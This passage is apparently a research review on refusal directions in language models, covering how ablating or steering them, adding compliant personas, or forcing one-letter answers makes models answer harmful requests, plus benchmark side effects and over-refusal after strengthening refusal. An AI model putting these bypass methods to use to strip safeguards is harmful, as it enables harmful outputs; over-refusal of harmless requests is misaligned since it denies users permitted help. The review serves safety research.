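Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, both as differences in mean activations. For the prompt direction, they compared prompts the model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, averaging over the template tokens after the request. For the reasoning direction, they compared reasoning traces that always led to refusal with traces that always led to compliance, averaging over every token of the trace. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, and they infer from this that several directions contribute to refusal.

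Because the cosine between the prompt direction and the reasoning direction is low, a researcher who tracks only the prompt direction could miss a refusal that forms during the reasoning. The low cosine is weaker evidence of two separate mechanisms, because a change of token position alone can rotate a direction, as with the directions that Zhao and colleagues took from the last instruction token and the template. Traces that end in refusal also tend to discuss laws and policies, so the reasoning direction may partly capture that vocabulary.

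The researchers then ablated each direction on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. In the distilled Llama, removing the reasoning direction raised the average compliance score to 0.89, while removing the prompt direction raised it only to 0.29. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction gave slightly higher scores, 0.56 to 0.82 against 0.50 to 0.71 for the reasoning direction. The GPT-OSS score for the prompt direction is hard to interpret because 40% of its runs never finished and counted as zero. Ablation was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and it lowered most scores on reasoning benchmarks.

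These interventions cannot show when the decision forms. They removed each direction at every token, from the request to the reply, so a direction measured in the reasoning may have had its effect while the model was still processing the request. The evidence about timing comes from the resampled traces.

### Steering with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They tested the distilled Llama on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that it normally refused. They subtracted a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt and varied what happened to the written reasoning.

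| Reasoning trace | Direction subtracted during the reply | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

In the last row, steering was applied while the model wrote its reasoning trace but not during the reply, and the trace alone was enough to make the model answer almost half the requests. The direction therefore acts partly by changing what the model writes in the trace, which then influences the reply as any other text in the context would. Taking the direction from the end of the reasoning instead made little difference, and the model answered 43% of requests when the original trace stayed in place.

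Yang and colleagues also conclude that the original trace reinforces refusal, because compliance rose from 39% to 70% when they removed it. Testing this would require a run with neither a trace nor steering, since a model trained to reason might refuse less often when it cannot reason. The study covers one model, and steering worked much better at some layers than at others.

Counting refusals is also harder in reasoning models. In 50 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, matching stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a version of Llama Guard caught 84%, so they used Llama Guard.

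### Two places where the refusal signal drops

Other researchers disagree about where the refusal signal weakens along the reasoning trace. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the final token of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the refusal score rose to a plateau and then fell sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no fall. The researchers conclude that the less-aligned models' internal states favor refusal until just before they answer.

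The plateau may reflect harmful subject matter more than an intention to refuse, because the probe was trained on refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from UltraChat. Doda's final-token probes also gave high scores in the middle of safe prompts. However, the closing tokens do seem to affect refusal. When Yin and colleagues switched off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score at those tokens, poorly aligned models gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time.

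Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found the drop at the start of the trace instead. They studied some of the same distilled models, but took the refusal directions from the corresponding instruction-tuned models and averaged the projections over all layers. The distilled models' projections were similar to those of their instruction-tuned counterparts while the models processed the request, then dropped at the first generated token. The drop was large in the distilled Llama and small in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen.

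At the first token, an instruction-tuned model usually begins an apology, while a distilled model writes a word such as "Okay". Much of the gap in projection could reflect this difference in wording. The distilled models also open this way when they go on to refuse, so a low projection at the first token does not mean the model will comply. However, forcing the trace to begin with the word "Safety" cut the share of harmful requests answered from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen. Adding the refusal direction at that point had a similar effect.

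Both drops could be real, because the two studies use different directions, layers and reference models. Applying both measurements to the same traces would show whether the signal falls twice or each method detects only one change.

### Persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested how a direction for a compliant persona interacts with refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote eight system prompts telling the model to give full and direct answers and eight telling it to withhold information. They paired each with 15 questions and kept about 200 examples of each kind in which the model followed the system prompt. The persona direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at the last token of the prompt. They computed the refusal direction in the usual way from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts.

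Several of the withholding prompts used to compute the persona direction tell the model to refuse or deflect, so the direction may partly run from refusing on instruction to answering. Its cosine with the ordinary refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that these values are too small for the persona vector simply to cancel the refusal signal, but whether it can also depends on the vector's length. A vector of length 30 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers the refusal projection by 5.4, which would be enough if harmful and harmless requests were only 5 units apart along the refusal direction.

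In every steered run, the researchers added the persona vector at layer 20. They then added the refusal direction or removed the persona direction at other points. The table shows refusal rates on 313 harmful requests, measured by phrase matching.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
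| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal normally and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. But the apparent location of the block follows largely from their choice to add the persona vector at layer 20. Removing the persona direction at that layer deletes the vector they just added, so refusal should return to roughly its normal rate. Removal at layer 18 has no effect on the vector because it hasn't been added yet. By layer 24, other components have had time to pass on the vector's influence, which would explain why removal there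 restores less refusal. If they had added the vector at layer 10, the effective layers might have been 10 to 12.

Adding refusal at layer 14 is also a poor test of order. Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of Llama's replies in this condition unsafe, yet GPT-4o gave them an average score of only 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information. The replies were apparently neither refusals nor useful answers, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a separate failure.

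The results show an interaction, since the persona vector strongly suppresses refusal and removing a random direction does not restore it. To test whether persona acts downstream of the refusal signal, an experimenter could add the vector at several depths and measure the refusal projection in later layers. If the projection stayed high while refusals disappeared, that would suggest the persona vector blocks the signal from being expressed. If the projection fell, the vector would be weakening the signal itself.

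### Requiring a single letter

The requested answer format can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers removed the answer options and reworded 830 of the questions to make sense without them. They put each open-ended version to Llama 3.1 8B ten times and to Qwen3 8B eight times.

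Most WMDP questions did not trigger refusals when asked without their answer options. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in 1.3%. When the options were restored and the models had to answer with a single letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused most of the time. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on questions they had never refused. WMDP scores therefore indicate what a model knows, but they are weak evidence of whether it would refuse to explain it.

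Activations along the refusal direction changed in the same way. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine between layer 11 activations and this direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice format. For comparison, it was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for openly harmful ones. In Qwen, the values were near zero in both formats, and the sample of refused questions was small.

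The cosine can fall without the refusal signal weakening, because it also depends on the activation's length. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and an open-ended question gives an activation of (1, 9), with a cosine of 0.11. If the answer instruction adds 19 to the second entry, the activation becomes (1, 28) and the cosine falls to 0.036, but the projection is still 1. Activations probably don't triple in length, but comparing projections would rule this out. The open-ended cosines rise with how often Llama refuses a question, while the multiple-choice cosines do not, which is better evidence that the signal weakens.

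The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change in behaviour. When the prompt included the options but not this instruction, the probability of the word that usually opens Llama's refusals was about 0.5 on the questions it tended to refuse. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message lowered that probability to about 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice had a much smaller effect.

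That drop occurs partly because the model follows the required format, which makes it begin with A, B, C or D instead of a refusal such as "I cannot". The researchers argue that choosing a letter also competes with refusal inside the model. When they removed ten attention heads that promoted the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This is evidence of some competition, but the probability remained far below 0.5, and nothing similar happened in Qwen.

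### Designing experiments across contexts

A harm detector calibrated on open-ended requests could score a hazardous question as nearly harmless when the same question arrives with an instruction to answer in one letter. To tell whether the harm signal has disappeared or the whole scale has shifted, an experimenter needs harmless questions in both formats. With s for the average score of each group, the comparison is

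change = [s(hazardous, open) − s(harmless, open)] − [s(hazardous, letter) − s(harmless, letter)]

Llama's cosines for the first three groups were roughly 0.115, 0.03 and 0.036. If harmless multiple-choice questions also scored 0.03, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts would shrink from 0.085 to 0.006, and the answer format would have nearly erased the signal. If they scored −0.05, the gap would be 0.086, and the format would only have moved the threshold. The same comparison can be used to test personas set by system prompts.

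Experiments on reasoning models also need several traces per prompt. With only one, researchers may label a request as refused even though two out of five traces would have led to an answer, and a direction computed from such labels mixes the two outcomes. Labelling each trace separately avoids this. To find when the model decides whether to refuse, researchers could ablate a direction only while the model processes the request, only while it reasons, or only while it replies. If ablation during the request changed the opening sentence of the trace and ablation during the reply had little effect, the direction would be influencing refusal mainly through the reasoning.

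## What else changes when a refusal direction is removed

Ablating a refusal direction can make a model answer harmful requests, but it may also make the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to repeat a popular myth. These side effects matter for interpreting the ablation as well as for the model's usefulness. If refusals stop and little else changes, the direction has a fairly specific role, but if other abilities decline too, the model may be refusing less partly because the removal damaged it.

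### How removing one direction could affect other abilities

Directional ablation deletes everything that lies along the direction, whatever it represents. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model represents doubt about a claim along (1, 0), so the cosine between the two is 0.6. An activation with 5 units of doubt, (5, 0), has a refusal projection of 3. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has only 3.2 units of doubt. In general, if c is the cosine between the refusal direction and another concept's direction, then

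share of the other concept kept = 1 − c²

Removing the refusal direction leaves 64% of another direction's squared length when the cosine between them is 0.6, 91% when it is 0.3 and 99% when it is 0.1. Slight overlaps, which are usual in a space with thousands of dimensions, therefore have very little effect. The abilities most at risk are those that resemble refusal in some way, such as rejecting a false premise.

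Removing a poorly estimated refusal direction can damage a model even if the true direction overlaps with nothing else. Suppose refusal lies along (1, 0), but the harmful prompts were also more formal than the harmless ones, and formality lies along (0, 1). The difference in means might then point along (0.8, 0.6). Removing it leaves 36% of the refusal signal and 64% of the formality signal, so the model may still refuse some requests while losing some information about formality.

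Removal also changes what later layers compute. For example, a component that detects trick questions might use the refusal direction as one of its inputs. Removing the direction would then make the component work less well, even if the component's own output were perpendicular to that direction. The formula above does not cover such effects, so researchers have to measure them.

### What a fair test needs

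Both versions of the model should answer the same questions, with the same template and scoring rule. Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. If the model loses L correct answers and gains G new ones out of n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

SE = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls by 2.1 points after the direction is removed. If the model lost 60 correct answers and gained 39, the standard error is 1.0 point, and the fall is just large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it lost 110 and gained 89, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the fall could easily be chance. The accuracy scores before and after are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from those scores alone whether the fall is significant.

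Removing a random direction shows what the procedure does without a particular target, but it is a lenient control. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the direction for any given concept averages about 0.02%, so removing the random direction should hardly affect that concept. Researchers choose the refusal direction because activations differ strongly along it. A stricter control would remove a direction with just as much variation in activations but no known link to refusal, and Tsatsos's direction for whether a prompt begins with "How" might work.

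The tests should also include free writing, because a model may still pick the right letter after its writing has deteriorated. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that requiring a one-letter answer already suppresses refusal, so multiple-choice questions may test the model under conditions where removing the direction has the least effect.

### Benchmark scores in 2024

Arditi and colleagues compared ablated and original models on four benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

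| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, the changes are small and go in both directions, which is consistent with chance variation. Arditi and colleagues report that, except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, all scores stayed within 99% confidence intervals of the originals. This is a weak standard because, for a model that scores 75% on 1,000 questions, the interval extends about 3.5 points each way, so a real loss of 2 or 3 points would fall within it. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell for every model in the table, and that consistency is more informative than whether any single fall exceeded its interval.

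The benchmark prompts had no chat template, following a public leaderboard's practice at the time. Since the refusal direction came from template tokens, these scores may understate the effect on ordinary chat. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way. They also measured how well the models predicted standard texts and model-generated replies, and found that ablation disturbed these predictions less than adding or subtracting a vector did.

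### Why TruthfulQA falls

TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is why removing refusal changes the answers. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also lowered TruthfulQA scores, so the effect is not limited to removing a direction.

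On this explanation, the model retains the facts but is less likely to reject a false premise. The ablated Llama 3 70B had kept at least one relevant fact, since it explained that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat. Alternatively, the refusal direction may overlap with the model's representation of truth or doubt, as in the example above. Scores by category could help distinguish these explanations. If the cause involves reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects, scores should fall mainly on conspiracies and stereotypes and change little on harmless misconceptions.

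*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* repeated the TruthfulQA test on newer models in 2025, comparing the difference-in-means direction with the direction found by its gradient search.

| Model | No intervention | Difference in means removed | Gradient-based direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
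| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the difference-in-means direction caused an average loss of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the gradient-based direction. Removing either one led to harmful answers about equally often, so a weaker effect on refusal does not explain the smaller loss. Some of the loss from removing the difference-in-means direction therefore seems avoidable, as one would expect if that direction includes signals other than refusal.

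The remaining 3.1 points may come from something that refusal and truthful answers share. But the search protected only the model's answers to everyday Alpaca instructions. If few of those instructions contained a misleading premise, the search would have done little to preserve the answers to TruthfulQA.

These losses are larger than those reported in 2024, but the two studies used different models and different prompts to find the directions, so newer models are not necessarily more vulnerable.

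### Removing a random direction instead

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested six chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and included a random-direction control. They gave the models 1,000 MMLU questions and allowed at most four tokens per answer.

They mainly studied whether a model recognises that someone else has manipulated its reply. They made the model start a harmful reply with an opening chosen by an automated procedure, let it continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The recognition gap is the share of ordinary replies the model says it intended, minus the share of manipulated replies it says it intended. A large positive gap means the model disowns manipulated replies much more often than ordinary ones. In the table, MMLU scores are percentages, gaps are in percentage points, and the last column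 shows the average over ten random directions.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, refusal removed | MMLU, random removed | Gap, original | Gap, refusal removed | Gap, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
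| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Not reported |

Removing the refusal direction noticeably lowered the MMLU score only in Qwen3 32B, by 2.1 points. This is 2.8% of the original score, not 2.1% as the paper states. The drop may be due to chance, since the paper gives no error bars and doesn't report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across the six models, the score changed by an average of −0.1 points after removing the refusal direction and +0.1 points after removing a random one.

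Removing a refusal direction can change a model's predictions substantially without lowering its MMLU score. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far removal changed next-word probabilities on harmless prompts. The divergence was at most 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and the two smaller Qwen3 models, but 1.81 in Gemma 3 12B, whose MMLU score rose by 0.1 points. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.81 means that the words the original model favoured became about six times less likely, on a geometric average.

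Removal also raised harmful answers in Gemma 3 12B by only 10.6 points, an unusually small effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they had not found a clean refusal direction in this model. A poorly estimated direction should produce this pattern of a large change in ordinary behaviour and little change in refusal. The change in ordinary behaviour did not show up in MMLU scores at all. The test also has a problem, since Qwen3 14B scored lower than Qwen3 8B. Some correct answers may not have been counted because of the four-token limit or the scoring rule.

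Removing the refusal direction changed the recognition gap far more than it changed MMLU scores. In the five models with a clear gap, the gap fell to 2.4 points or less. Part of this drop follows from the loss of refusal itself. An original model usually refuses a harmful request and then readily claims the refusal as intended. After ablation, its ordinary replies are often harmful too, like the manipulated ones, so the gap would shrink even if the model judged each reply as before.

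The share of manipulated replies that the model claims as its own is better evidence, because it does not depend on the ordinary replies. After the refusal direction was removed, this share rose from 28.6% to 60.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by about as much in the two smaller Qwen3 models. Removal therefore also seems to affect whether these models later disown a harmful reply.

The random-direction control complicates this conclusion. In Qwen3 14B, removing any of the ten random directions reduced the gap from 41.8 points to between −4.4 and −1.8. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the gap is also sensitive to large interventions along other directions. But removing a random direction should be a small intervention, and it is odd that ten different ones had almost the same large effect. The editing procedure may change the model regardless of the direction, and running it without removing anything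 would test this. Alternatively, a few very large entries in the residual stream may make even a random removal substantial. In Gemma 3 27B, the control worked as intended, since removing random directions left the gap at 14.7 points or more.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses when they tested their four reasoning models on harder tasks. They used AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning problems). The ablated models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score. A drop of this size would reduce a score of 60 to between 42 and 57.

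Individual results are uncertain. The study's error bars cover one standard error each way, about a 68% interval, and AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If the comparisons were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 10 scores would fall about 2% of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because each model appears in three of them, and the benchmark results include no control in which a random direction was removed.

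The difference from MMLU may arise because these tasks are harder, and a small disturbance matters more on a problem the model can barely solve. Answer format alone cannot explain the difference, since GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice.

Longer outputs give errors more chances to accumulate. Suppose removal adds a 0.5% risk, at each step of a solution, of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. Accuracy would fall by 0.5% on one-step answers and by 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, on 50-step solutions. Models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the effect might be smaller. Arditi and colleagues found no consistent loss on GSM8K, where solutions also take several steps, but those problems are much shorter and easier.

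Longer traces are also more likely to fail altogether. After ablation, some of the reasoning looped endlessly or became gibberish. On harmful prompts, removing the reasoning direction raised the share of unfinished outputs from 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%. If the rates on the benchmarks were similar, unfinished outputs would explain only a small part of the larger losses.

The choice of direction may matter as much as the task. The benchmark results come from removing a direction taken from the reasoning trace, whereas Arditi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues removed directions taken from the end of the prompt. Because the reasoning direction is averaged over whole traces, it could include the model's tendency to stop and question the task, which may also help with mathematics. When Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the layer, they checked that outputs stayed coherent and complete, but they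 did not require answers to harmless prompts to stay the same.

They conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general abilities in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The losses are consistent with that, but a less precise direction could also explain them. Qwen3 8B is a good model for a direct test because both recent studies used it, although Nguyen and colleagues switched its reasoning off. An experimenter could remove the prompt direction, the reasoning direction and a random direction one at a time, and run MMLU and AIME with reasoning on and off in each case. If scores fell only when the reasoning direction was removed, the choice of direction would be the likely cause. If removing the prompt direction also lowered them, but only with reasoning on, longer outputs would be a better explanation.

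The extent of removal also seems to matter. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses on other tasks when removal is stronger.

### What strengthening the direction costs

If the refusal direction also affects other abilities, strengthening it should change them too. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this by permanently changing the weights so that the model's components write more of the direction into the residual stream. For a component with weight matrix W, the new matrix is

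W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

where ŝ is the refusal direction, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input x, the change adds α(w̄·x) times ŝ to the component's output. The factor w̄·x is simply the average entry of the component's normal output, so nothing in the formula makes the push larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

The table shows results for nine chat models, and its last three columns give changes in percentage points. The harmless requests are 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

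| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | BoolQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 98.4% → 99.8% | 99.4% → 99.0% | +0.2 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% → 100% | 98.8% → 99.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | −0.5 | −4.4 | +2.0 |
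| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8% → 99.6% | 99.6% → 98.6% | −0.4 | −2.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9% → 100% | 100% → 99.4% | +0.1 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The two smallest models lost the most usefulness. Qwen2.5 0.5B failed to answer about 37 more of the 512 harmless requests. Everyday instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, so the loss is probably larger on harmless requests that sound alarming, as it was on XSTest when He and colleagues strengthened a refusal latent.

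Abu Shairah and colleagues stress that average scores over six benchmarks barely changed, but those averages combine gains and losses. Qwen2.5 14B's average rose by 0.2 points because a gain of 2.9 on TruthfulQA outweighed a loss of 2.2 on BoolQ. BoolQ scores fell in seven of the nine models. Strengthening refusal may make a model more likely to answer "no", which would lower its score even if it understood the questions as well as before. Counting the yes and no answers would show whether this happened.

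Strengthening the direction raised TruthfulQA scores in all nine models, whereas removing it lowers them. Three Qwen2.5 models appear in both this study and the 2025 comparison. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the scores of the 3B, 7B and 14B models by 3.0, 4.4 and 7.5 points, while strengthening the direction raised them by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.9. The models' original scores differ by up to 1.8 points between the two studies, so the sizes of these changes are only roughly comparable. But general damage from removing the direction would not explain why strengthening it improves the score, so refusal and TruthfulQA answers seem to share a causal influence.

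A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more truthful in general. The benchmark may reward caution, and another of the study's experiments shows that the score can rise while the model gets worse. The researchers also strengthened refusal in Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. Because these models rarely refuse, the researchers found a direction by adding a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt for testing. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the intervention raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.5% to 46.0% and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.3 points.

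When they computed the direction in that model without the system prompt, refusals fell to 18.4% instead. MMLU dropped by 5.2 points and four other benchmarks by 6.1 to 7.4, but TruthfulQA rose by 3.3. This is direct evidence that an edit based on a poor estimate of the direction can damage a model without strengthening refusal. The three larger Dolphin models lost little on most benchmarks even with the poorer estimate.

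### The cost by type of ability

Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely change when a refusal direction is removed carefully. School-level mathematics also seems to be almost unaffected, although Arditi and colleagues tested it on models from 2023 and early 2024. The most consistent side effect is a lower score on questions that invite misconceptions, and a better estimate of the direction reduces the drop. Long reasoning also got worse in most of the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, but they used a different kind of direction and had no random control on the benchmarks. Random directions also affect how a model judges its own replies, so it is hard to say how much of the change in those judgements comes from losing refusal.

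None of these studies tested coding, tool use or long conversations, or measured what an ablated model does when it cannot properly answer a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a safety direction also reduced Gemma's refusals of incomplete and unsupported requests. Instead of refusing, the model may ask for clarification or invent an answer. An ordinary accuracy score would not reveal the difference, because it counts both a made-up answer and an admission of ignorance as wrong.
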